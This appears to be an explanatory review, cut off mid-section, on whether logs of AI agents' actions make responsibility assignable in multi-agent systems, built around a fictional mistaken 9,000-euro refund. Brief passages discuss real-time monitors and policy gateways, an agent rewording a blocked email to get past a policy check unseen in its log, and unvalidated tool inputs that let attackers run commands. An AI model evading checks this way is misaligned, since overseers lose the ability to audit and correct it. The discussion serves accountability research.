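# Whether transparency of agent actions enables accountability in multi-agent AI systems

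## What a log of agent actions contains and what accountability requires

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, such as by sending messages, running code or making payments. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals and the less a human guides it. An image classifier has very little agency, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday for its user has much more. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass work or information to one another, whether one organisation runs them all or each belongs to a different one.

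Companies seem to be adopting agents faster than they are working out how to govern them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, and 21% said they had a mature governance model for them. A common proposal for closing that gap is to have every agent log what it does, so that people can establish afterwards who was responsible for a failure and make them answer for it. Some critics reply that no record settles how responsibility divides among many contributors. Others reply that it takes courts, regulators and contracts, not just records, to make people answer. Who is right depends largely on what such a log contains and what "accountability" means.

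### A refund that passes through three agents

Suppose a customer asks an online retailer for a refund of 900 euros. The retailer's intake agent opens a refund request for 9,000, perhaps because the customer typed "900.0" and the agent lost the decimal point. The retailer also pays a software vendor for a checking agent, which must stop any refund above 5,000 that lacks human approval. Nobody has approved this one, but the checking agent raises no objection. The retailer's system treats ten seconds without an objection as clearance, so the intake agent sends a payment order to the retailer's bank, and the bank's payment agent transfers 9,000 to the customer, which is 8,100 too much.

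The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. For this refund the principal is the retailer, even though it runs only one of the three agents. The vendor and the bank are deployers, Chan and colleagues' term for those who operate an agent and provide it to others. The delegation chain is the sequence of hand-overs from the principal to the final action. Here the retailer delegates to its intake agent, which hands over to the payment agent, which makes the transfer. The checking agent is outside this chain, and its only task is to interrupt it. Real systems can be much more tangled. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how systems decide what agents may do, describes how delegation can branch, merge and run between peers.

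### The log entries, and what they leave out

A log is the stored record of agents' inputs, outputs, messages and tool calls. Engineers call the log of a single run a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has two relevant sets of draft conventions. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers an agent's use of a tool, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers calls to an agent. The entries below are fictional, but most of their fields have counterparts in those drafts.

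| Entry | Time | Log kept by | Called from | Agent | Operation | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Retailer | – | Intake | Read customer message | (blank) | Completed |
| 2 | 10:02:13 | Retailer | Entry 1 | Intake | Run tool "create refund" | Order 4417; amount 9,000 | Request R-208 open |
| 3 | 10:02:14 | Retailer | Entry 1 | Intake | Call checking agent | R-208; amount 9,000 | Delivered |
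| 4 | 10:02:24 | Retailer | Entry 1 | Intake | Call payment agent | R-208; amount 9,000 | Accepted |
| 5 | 10:02:26 | Bank | Entry 4 | Payment | Run tool "send transfer" | R-208; amount 9,000 | Paid |

The time field shows the order of events. "Called from" gives the number of the entry that triggered this one, so a reader can trace entry 5 back to entry 4 and then to entry 1. The agent field identifies the software; the OpenTelemetry draft has fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, and for the underlying model. The operation is the kind of step the agent took. The arguments are what it passed to the tool or other agent, and the result is what came back.

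An investigator can learn from this log that the amount was already 9,000 when the refund request opened, so the error occurred in entry 2 or earlier. The bank did not change the figure, and ten seconds passed between the call to the checking agent and the payment order.

This log also records more than OpenTelemetry's default settings would. OpenTelemetry's draft conventions make the arguments and results of tool calls optional, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information, and by default leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs. The draft gives three reasons for leaving these out: storage costs, regulation and the need to restrict who can read the material. The only field it requires in every tool-call record is the name of the operation. Under the default settings, entry 5 would record that a payment agent ran a tool called "send transfer" at 10:02:26, but the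 log would not include the figure of 9,000.

Even the generous version of the log has gaps, some of which matter more than its entries. Entry 1 leaves out the customer's message, so nobody can tell from the log whether the intake agent misread 900 as 9,000 or correctly recorded what the customer wrote.

The agent's reasons are often missing too. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, results and timings, while fewer keep an agent's reasoning or the permissions behind its actions. Most of these are research systems, and OpenTelemetry records even less by default. Analysts can try to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards with tools such as Watson, which is covered in the survey and generates candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but the result is an inference about the agent rather than something the agent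 produced.

The entries also contain nothing about authority. None of the fields that OpenTelemetry lists for calling an agent names a principal, a grant of authority or an approval. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does include the caller's verified identity and the scopes of its authorisation for each call from one agent to another. In the refund case, that might establish that the intake agent held a valid permission to open refunds. It would not establish whether this particular action fell within what the principal had delegated, which Surapani and colleagues treat as a separate question from identity. To find out whether the retailer meant the permission to cover 9,000 without a human's approval, an investigator would have to look at the retailer's instructions and its contract with the vendor.

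The rule about refunds above 5,000 depends on human approval, but the log has no field for approval, so we cannot tell from the log whether the system complied. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers checking a rule mechanically against a log and allows three outcomes: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. The paper proves that if any field the rule needs is absent from every relevant entry, the outcome is undecidable, however many events the log holds. In this case, a manager could have approved the refund by phone without the log recording it.

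The log also has no entry from the vendor's checking agent. The agent may never have run because the vendor's service was down. It may have run and let the refund through, or it may have objected and the objection was lost on the way back. These explanations point to different faults, possibly at different companies, and the log is consistent with all of them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their measure of how fully a log covers a run. The measure does not distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that left no record. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary, and they call the problem open.

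The vendor's log might settle the question, but the retailer does not have it. According to Chan and colleagues, a deployer generally has access to all of its agent's outputs, while the provider of a tool or service sees only the part that concerns its service. The bank sees a well-formed order for 9,000 but not the 900. Entry 5 can be linked to entry 4 only because the bank kept an identifier that the retailer sent. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems preserve such links between agents less consistently than records of each agent's own actions.

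### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complains that people use "accountability" for all kinds of good intentions, and proposes a narrow definition that an observer can check against practice. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum is whatever body the actor owes the account to, such as a court, a regulator, a customer or a board. Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but people who work on AI have since widely adopted his definition.

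Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires possible consequences for the actor, and some consider reporting, justification and debate enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, even if no one imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from supplying information without commitment. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because the word leaves room for forums that approve of what the actor did, and for ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress.

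Suppose the vendor in the refund case sends the retailer a complete trace of its checking agent, unasked, and the matter ends there. The retailer has gained only information. If the contract also lets the retailer demand an explanation, question the vendor's engineers and withhold the monthly fee, then the retailer is a forum and the vendor has to answer to it, even if the trace is much less detailed.

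A forum need not be the principal. A court that hears the dispute between retailer and vendor is neither company's principal, and the regulator that supervises the bank is not the bank's principal. These forums will also want different things. The court will ask what the contract required of the checking agent, the regulator will ask whether the bank's controls were adequate, and the retailer's auditors will want to know where 8,100 euros went. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. (The better-known problem of many hands is the difficulty of working out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct.) Accountability in his sense concerns past conduct. The rule about refunds above 5,000 is a control, meant to direct conduct in advance, and accountability starts when somebody has to explain why it did not work.

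Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies nearly the same test with the AI system itself as the actor. A forum must be able to request information from the system about its actions, discuss that information with it and sanction it. He concludes that today's AI fails this test in too many cases. A forum could perhaps question the vendor's checking agent, but it is hard to say what a fine would mean for the agent. The three companies and the people who work there are the parties with money, licences and contracts to lose. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies Bovens's definition to agentic AI and, drawing on earlier work by Wieringa, describes several actors, including developers and users, who owe explanations to several kinds of forum.

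Technical writers often use "accountability" in a narrower sense. Nian and colleagues define it as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Once an auditor has identified the responsible component, that definition is satisfied, but Bovens's is not, because nobody has yet had to answer for anything. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) finds the same narrow use across computer science, including research on multi-agent systems, where people tend to treat accountability as something to engineer through documentation, after-the-fact explanations or methods for locating responsibility. Some of the disagreement over whether logs deliver accountability is probably just a difference in definition.

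### Responsibility, blame and liability

The word "responsible" is similarly ambiguous. Causal responsibility concerns what made a difference to the outcome. If the intake agent had read 900, the checking agent had objected, or the payment agent had refused the order, the 9,000 would have stayed in the retailer's account, so all three were causally responsible.

Blame asks for more. To blame someone is to find fault with them, and that usually requires that they knew, or should have known, what was going on and could have acted differently. The bank received a valid order from an account holder with enough money. Its agent was among the causes of the loss, yet it is hard to see what the bank did wrong. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the combination of causal involvement and knowledge as the assumption underneath every existing accountability framework: for any serious outcome,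 at least one identifiable agent had enough of both to bear responsibility. (The paper itself argues that collectives of humans and AI agents can break the assumption.)

Legal liability is a consequence the law imposes on a party, typically a duty to compensate or to pay a penalty. It often follows blame, but the two can differ. For example, a contract might cap what the vendor owes at one month's fee, however badly its agent failed. Liability can also fall on an organisation as a unit. Bovens observes that most Western countries accept corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law, which lets a court hold an organisation to account without first establishing which individual did what.

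Accountability means having to answer for an action, whether or not one is to blame for it. For example, a bank that has to explain a payment to its regulator is accountable for that payment even if the regulator finds that the bank was not at fault.

### Transparency, explainability and auditability

Transparency means that someone outside the system can get information about what agents did. Chan and colleagues prefer the term "visibility" and distinguish both terms from explainability, which is whether anyone can understand why an AI system produced a particular output. The retailer's auditors can see the amount in entry 2, which is transparency. An account of how the model got from 900 to 9,000 would be an explanation, and the auditors could have either without the other.

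Auditability is more demanding than transparency. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and judge what it did. If the vendor published its whole log every night but kept it in an ordinary database table that its staff could edit, the log would be transparent but a poor basis for an audit. A sealed log that only a court-appointed expert may open can support an audit without being transparent. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Bovens similarly treats transparency in public administration as an important prerequisite for accountability, but not as sufficient, because information can be open to everyone without any particular forum examining it.

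### The claim in four steps

The argument from logs to accountability has to get from a table of entries to somebody who answers for the loss. The political scientist Olsen, in a 2015 passage that *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, describes accountability as "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", applying standards to the conduct and the reasons given for it, and having the capacity to sanction what falls short. For agent logs, the claim comes down to four steps:

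1. The log shows what happened. In the refund case, the intake agent opened a request for 9,000, the checking agent did not stop it, and the payment agent paid.
2. What happened shows who contributed, including anyone whose contribution was a failure to act.
3. Contribution shows who is responsible, in the sense of blame or of liability.
4. Some forum makes the responsible party answer, with consequences in prospect.

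Each of these steps can fail even when the other three hold.

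## The case that records of agents' actions make responsibility assignable

People who want agents to keep logs argue that software can leave a far fuller record of its conduct than a person can, and that nobody can assign responsibility fairly without a record. They rarely claim that a log is enough to hold anyone to account. A further argument, from economics, is that companies take more care when others can see what they contributed. In the refund case, the retailer lost 8,100 euros and its log does not show whether the vendor's checking agent ever ran. On this view, that gap is a defect in the logging that the companies could have fixed cheaply before anything went wrong.

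### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assess three ways of getting it.

An agent identifier shows the other parties to an interaction that an agent is taking part, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another company's software. The deployer can attach the identifier because the deployer runs the agent. An identifier can also point to an "agent card" that lists facts such as the results of safety tests, the tools the agent may use, and the people and companies behind it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a regulator who receives reports of an agent running financial scams could match the identifier on the transactions to the card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

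Real-time monitoring automatically checks an agent's actions as they happen. It works best for clear rules, such as limits on an agent's permissions, because the monitor has to decide at once. It can also combine information about several agents, which helps detect conduct such as price collusion that is visible only across a group. Monitoring does not require storing records, so on its own it may leave little evidence for a later inquiry.

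Activity logs can record an agent's inputs and outputs, as well as changes to the agent itself, such as an update to the underlying model. Harm can appear long after an agent has stopped running, so Chan and colleagues say companies may have to keep logs well beyond an agent's lifetime. Investigators may also have to combine the logs of two agents if one continued the other's work.

| Measure | What it records | Who would hold it | Use in the refund case |
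|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent took part, possibly which one and who is behind it | The deployer attaches it; counterparties, tool providers or regulators read it | The bank could see which agent sent the order and who runs it |
| Real-time monitoring | Breaches of clear rules and unusual patterns, as they happen | Deployers and providers of tools or services | The bank could hold the 9,000 until the retailer confirmed a human's approval |
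| Activity log | Selected inputs, outputs and tool calls | Deployers and tool providers, each for the part it sees | The vendor's log could show whether the checking agent ran |

Logs and shared identifiers are more useful together. If the retailer, the vendor and the bank each keep a log, shared identifiers make it much easier for an investigator to work out which entries concern the same refund.

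Some agents have no deployer in this sense, because a user can download a model and run it on their own hardware or on rented machines. For these agents, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could ask large customers to show that they have visibility measures, and that tool providers could refuse agents that lack identifiers. Neither method would catch every agent. For example, an agent could avoid a tool provider's checks by using its website as a human customer would. Chan and colleagues present these measures as options that need more research and do not call for immediate adoption.

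### What agents can record that people cannot

An employer learns what an employee did from supervision, periodic reviews and the employee's own account. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a study of how far the law and economics of agency apply to AI, points out that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail. Developers also know the agent's technical architecture and the data it learned from. They can read its "internal monologue", the intermediate reasoning it produces before it acts. They can also run experiments that nobody could run on an employee. In the refund case, for example, the vendor's engineers might restore the same version of the checking agent, give it the same request a thousand times and count how often it objects.

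Lawyers have reason to want such records. Kolt cites Bryan Casey, who argued in 2019 that the data logs of modern machines can indicate which party was at fault in an accident. He also cites Casey's work with Mark Lemley, which predicts that self-driving cars will record crashes better than people remember them. Logs could matter even more where liability depends on how well a company supervised its agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, makes principals liable for harm they cause by negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt thinks lawmakers could establish a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. If the vendor's log showed that the checking agent had failed to respond to forty of the previous hundred refunds and that nobody had looked into it, the retailer would have good evidence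 of negligent supervision. It is hard to see where else the retailer could find such evidence.

Kolt sees limits to monitoring, though. Agents that work at superhuman speed and scale are costly to monitor, and outsiders know little about how the leading companies build and test their agents. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so a log is probably much better evidence of what the agent did than of why. Kolt also notes that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them.

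The best-known version of this argument compares logs with aircraft flight recorders. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry an equivalent device that continuously stores sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, which would make it essential for establishing responsibility. Chan and colleagues cite the US rule on flight recorders and record-keeping rules for stockbrokers as evidence that detailed logging is already common in many fields.

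A flight recorder gives investigators evidence that does not depend on the memory or honesty of the people involved, and an agent's log could do the same. But an aircraft has one operator, the law requires the recorder, and official investigators have the power to open it. The refund passed through the agents of three companies, and none of the companies can open the others' logs.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, so it could require a flight recorder in each and read them all. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, and they would have to agree to use recorders. In open environments, there is no central authority to require them. Reid and colleagues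 warn that failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. The flight-recorder argument is therefore most convincing for a company's internal agents, where working out which company is responsible is also easiest.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable. They derive a separate condition for auditability from each of the five parts of a defensible audit verdict: the action in question, its context, whether it complied with the rules, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration.

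| Condition | The auditor's question | How the refund log does |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Fairly well: the calls and amounts are there, but the customer's message is missing |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Badly: no entry shows whether the check took place |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the system complied? | Not for the rule on human approval |
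| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | In part: the links run from the payment agent back to the intake agent, but no field records who authorised the refund |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Unknown: nothing in the entries shows whether anyone has altered them |

Any of the five can fail while the others hold. For lifecycle coverage, Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. A log of those two actions would look complete even if a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email and the agent had then reworded it and got a human's approval. An auditor who saw only that log could not tell whether the agent had complied from the start or had tried to get around the policy.

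They also propose measures for each condition, including the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. In the refund case there were at least four: opening the request, calling the checking agent, calling the payment agent and making the transfer. All four are in the log, so the score is 100% if the checking agent never ran. If it did run, its check was a fifth, unlogged action and the score is 80%. The auditor does not know whether it ran, and so cannot calculate the score. These measures compare the log with what really happened, so they are better suited to testing a logging system on known runs than to judging a log after an accident.

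The most practical part of the framework is the proof that a single missing field can make a rule undecidable, as the lack of an approval field does in the refund case. Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", but it affects every rule that depends on the missing field. Even if the retailer logged a million refunds in the same format, it could not check the approval rule for any refund above 5,000, or any other rule that mentions approval, such as a ban on employees approving refunds to themselves. The retailer can easily fix this by listing the fields that each rule needs before it deploys anything, comparing the list with its log format and adding an approval field that names the approver.

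This works only for rules that a machine can check from fields. Nian and colleagues exclude rules such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", which depend on meaning and context. A machine also can't check from fields whether the vendor took reasonable care, which a court would want to know.

The framework gives a necessary condition for accountability without claiming that it is sufficient. Even its necessity depends on the paper's narrow definition of accountability. A contract could require the vendor to explain and repay every mistaken refund above 5,000, whatever the cause, and the retailer could enforce it with little more than a bank statement. The vendor would then be accountable in Bovens's sense without an audit trail. But it could not show that the fault lay elsewhere, which suggests that good records partly protect the people who have to answer for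 mistakes.

### How good the evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their position with three studies. In the first, they tested whether existing systems are close to auditable. They used Agent Audit, a tool that scans an agent's code without running it, on six prominent open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. Agent Audit reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool function accepted input from the language model without validating it, which can let an attacker run commands or extract data.

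These findings are about security and relate only indirectly to auditability. It seems plausible that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but a badly secured agent could have an excellent log. The count of 617 may also be too high. Only 134 of the findings fell into the tool's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues used a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 raw findings and automatically classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Many of those reflected deliberate design choices in OpenClaw, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects. It is still a reason not to put much weight on the total.

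The second study measures the delay added by Aegis, software that sits between an agent's decision to use a tool and the tool itself. Aegis checks each call against a set of policies, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human, and it writes a signed record as it goes. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Language models typically take between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

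This is good evidence that delay is no excuse for failing to log. It is weaker evidence about other burdens, such as storage or the time that human reviewers spend on referred calls. A more important gap for multi-agent systems is that Aegis records the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call. In the refund case, it would record the payment agent's transfer very well but the retailer's part only incompletely. Nian and colleagues list full-chain attribution as an open problem.

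The third study examines what investigators can recover when logs are missing. Its method, implicit execution tracing, slightly adjusts each agent's word choice according to a secret key. Someone who holds the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a finished text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the words and word fragments that models produce) to the right agent. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the baselines. Blind guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The baselines scored well below that, which suggests that this measure is stricter than a simple share of correct guesses, but the result is still a weak basis for blaming anyone.

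Tracing also shows which agent wrote a text, not which agent is responsible for an action. It could help establish which agent wrote a misleading summary, but not which one released a payment. It cannot check compliance or repair an altered log, and each agent's developer must build in the tracing signal beforehand. Nobody has yet tested it against an attacker who targets that signal.

Nian and colleagues developed the tools used in all three studies, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not carried out a complete audit, from logging to verdict, on any deployed system. The studies provide strong evidence that good logging is technically feasible, but they do not show that it leads people to assign responsibility correctly.

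### Why visible effort could make firms more careful

Records may also affect what companies do before anything goes wrong. The classic economic model is Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which describes teams whose members can see what they produce together but not how hard each of them worked. The example below uses the assumptions in Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), a set of notes that completes Holmström's proof.

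We can model the retailer and the vendor as a team of two. They put effort a₁ and a₂ into testing and maintaining their agents. The joint benefit is a₁ + a₂, and effort a costs a firm a²/2.

Suppose the two firms split the benefit equally. Each extra unit of effort by the retailer produces one unit of benefit, but the retailer keeps only half. It therefore stops where the marginal cost of effort, a, reaches 1/2. The vendor does the same. The joint benefit is then 1, each firm's cost is 1/8, and the surplus is 0.75. If both had chosen effort 1, the benefit would have been 2, the total cost 1 and the surplus 1. The firms lose a quarter of the possible surplus because each pays the full cost of its own effort but gets only half the benefit.

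Splitting the benefit differently does not solve the problem. Suppose both firms are at effort 1 and one drops to 0.9. The joint benefit falls by 0.1 and the firm saves 0.095 in costs, so its income has to fall by at least 0.095 to deter it. Because nobody can tell which firm slackened, the other firm's income has to fall by just as much. Together they would have to lose at least 0.19, but there is only 0.1 less to share. Holmström's theorem shows more generally that if a team divides exactly what it produces and can observe only the total, no way of sharing it leads everyone to choose the efficient level of effort.

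When each firm's effort is visible, the contract can pay a firm 1 if its effort was 1 and nothing if it was less. Each firm then does best by putting in full effort, which earns it 1/2 after costs, so the firms can attain the full surplus of 1.

Border shows that the firms can also get full effort without anyone observing it, if they are willing to give up part of the joint benefit. Each firm receives 0.9 when the joint benefit reaches 2 and nothing when it falls short, so neither will cut its effort as long as the other keeps to 1. But 0.2 goes to neither firm even when both make full effort, and a careful vendor receives nothing if the retailer is careless. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, also found that such schemes do not generally produce efficient effort when team members dislike risk. With records of each firm's actions, the contract can penalise only the firm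 that fell short.

The model requires the firms' effort to be visible, but an agent log records their agents' actions. A vendor might test its checking agent thoroughly and still see it fail, or skip the tests and see it work by luck. Holmstrom (1981), an earlier version of the paper, derives conditions under which monitoring is informative and therefore valuable. By that standard, a record of which tests the vendor ran and how quickly its staff responded to warnings might improve incentives more than a perfect trace of tool calls.

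### When watching actions makes conduct worse

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) gives a reason to be careful about what to make visible. It models an expert who acts for a principal who does not know how able the expert is. The expert has private information about the right decision and wants to look competent. If the principal sees only the outcome, the expert does best by using that information. If the principal can see the decision itself, the expert may ignore the information and do whatever people expect a competent expert to do. Decisions then get worse, and the principal has more trouble telling good experts from bad ones because they all behave alike. Whether observing decisions does harm depends on what sort of information the expert has.

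If the vendor knows the retailer will read the checking agent's log, it might set the agent to object to every unusual refund, even when its own data suggest most are genuine. The log would make the vendor look careful, while honest customers waited for their money and the retailer paid staff to clear the objections.

Holmström and Prat reach different conclusions about visibility because they model different situations. In Holmström's model, the observer sees effort, and more effort is better for the team up to the efficient level. In Prat's, the observer sees a choice but lacks the information needed to tell whether it was right. The refund case involves both. Running the checking agent is close to a matter of effort, so a log of whether it ran should improve the vendor's conduct. Deciding when to object takes judgement, and the retailer would learn more about that from how the cases turned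 out, such as how many of the blocked refunds were legitimate.

Both economists were writing about human agents, who care about pay or reputation. Kolt makes a similar point about agency theory in general, which was developed around humans. He quotes Lemley and Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money". He adds that when an AI agent fails, the cause is often a lack of competence, which better incentives would not fix. So neither model is much use for predicting how the checking agent would respond to having its actions logged. They apply more naturally to the vendor, whose managers have fees and a reputation to lose.

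### Privacy and the power of those who hold the records

Logs detailed enough to assign responsibility are also detailed enough to spy on people, an objection Chan and colleagues raise themselves. If agents take over much of what people do, information about agents becomes information about their users. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because a few deployers would handle so much of the activity, and governments or deployers could abuse that concentration. The problem would be worse if computing providers also monitored their customers, because there are so few providers that they would be monitoring much of society.

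The second worry is that certification could reduce competition. If banks and shops accept only agents from certified deployers, users will have to go through those deployers, even if their logging is intrusive or their products are unsuitable. Certification could then strengthen the powerful companies it is meant to hold to account.

Chan and colleagues reply that collection should be proportionate to risk and that access should be the minimum necessary. Some readers might get only summary statistics, while others might get records without names. A regulator could obtain identifiable records by showing a compelling need, perhaps with the approval of an independent adjudicator. There are precedents for linking access to risk. For example, the US derivatives regulator collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a set threshold. To address concentration, Chan and colleagues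 suggest starting with voluntary standards, requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools, and supporting free ways to certify an agent, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues free security certificates to websites.

The reply is more convincing about who may read the records than about how much to collect. Summary statistics can show a regulator that refund errors are rising, but not which company caused a particular error. Establishing that requires an identifiable record, kept until someone with the authority to read it asks for it. Some business customers pay to avoid having such records kept. When Chan and colleagues wrote, cloud providers were offering language models with no logging of inputs or outputs, and Google's version deleted its short-term logs after 72 hours. If the vendor had built its checking agent on such a service and kept no log of its own, the record would have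 been gone by the time the retailer noticed the missing 8,100 euros at the end of the month. Nian and colleagues also mention redaction and encryption as possible compromises, but their paper does not establish which privacy protections would leave a record good enough for an audit.

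## The case that no record settles responsibility shared among many agents

Suppose the retailer, the vendor and the bank had all given a single investigator complete, accurate logs of what every agent received, did and passed on in handling the 9,000-euro refund. Several philosophers have argued that an investigator in this position might still find nobody to blame. Blame usually requires that someone contributed to the harm, was at fault and could have acted differently. When many parties contribute, each may fail at least one of those tests.

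### Many hands

The argument is older than AI agents. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that many officials contribute in many ways to a modern government's decisions, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. On his account, personal responsibility has a causal and a volitional criterion, each with its own excuses. An official might say that the policy would have gone ahead without her, or that she did not know what it would lead to, and if every official has a good excuse, none of them can be blamed.

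Thompson preferred to judge each person's contribution and excuses separately rather than conclude that nobody is responsible. He thought the usual responses to the problem, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. Logs would help in judging individuals. If the vendor claims that its checking agent never received the refund request, the retailer's log entry recording delivery is evidence against that claim. Logs are less useful against excuses about knowledge, such as an engineer's claim that nobody told him about the 5,000 limit.

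Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm when their faulty actions caused it, and accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She identified four barriers to accountability when computers are involved. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, examines how machine learning has changed each barrier.

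| Barrier | What it obscures | In the refund case | Would a complete log help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Who caused the harm | Three companies contributed, as did the developers of the underlying models | Yes, a great deal |
| "Bugs" | Whether anyone was at fault | The vendor says every checking agent misses a few refunds | Partly: it gives the error rate, but not the rate the retailer should have to accept |
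| The computer as scapegoat | Which people should answer | The retailer tells its auditors that "the agent misread it" | Only if it names the people who configured and approved the agent |
| Ownership without liability | Nothing; it cuts the link between blame and having to answer | The vendor's terms of service exclude all losses | No |

Cooper and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the first barrier. They call tracing harm through layers of borrowed models and software "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". The second is harder. They imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is expected, based on tests, to be 94% accurate. If it is 94% accurate in use, its developers can describe each mistaken diagnosis as an expected error. A perfect log would confirm their figure without settling whether 94% was good enough to release the system.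 Judging that requires a standard of care, which can change. For example, a new debugging tool can make an error that programmers once excused as inevitable look negligent.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, goes further and argues that for some actions of learning machines, nobody is responsible at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
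2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who has control. The operator is responsible while the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
3. A machine that learns while it works can change its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

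One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise the average waiting time, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. The system learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias also thinks society will not give such machines up, so morality and the law have to deal with the responsibility gap somehow.

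A log of every movement of the lift would not close this gap. The argument is about what people could control at the time, and an investigator reads the log only afterwards. But records do affect who is responsible for the next failure. Once the logs show that the lift strands people whenever there is a conference in the building, the manufacturer can foresee the problem and no longer has an excuse. For any one kind of failure, the gap should therefore shrink as records accumulate, provided that somebody reads them.

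The third premise only partly fits today's agents. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before release, so an agent built on one does not rewrite its own rules in the way Matthias describes, even if it keeps notes between tasks. Its behavior is still hard to predict, however. Matthias also argues that designers transfer some of their control to the machine's environment, which seems a bigger problem when that environment includes other companies' agents.

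Matthias narrows his conclusion in a footnote, conceding that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. Similarly, a company that cannot predict what its agent will do can still choose whether to deploy it and what limits to set. More recently, Matthias has emphasised power as well as control. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that society cannot close the gap without taking on large technology firms, such as Apple and Google, and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

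### A decision that most of the group would reject

The *discursive dilemma*, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has used to argue that groups can act without any of their members being responsible, can arise even when machines are predictable. Suppose the retailer has three agents that decide whether to close the accounts of customers suspected of refund fraud. The retailer's policy is to close an account if the customer's latest claim was false and the customer had received an earlier warning. The agents vote on each condition, and the system applies the policy to the results.

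| | Was the claim false? | Did the warning arrive? | Should the account close, on this agent's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |
| What the system does | | | Closes the account |

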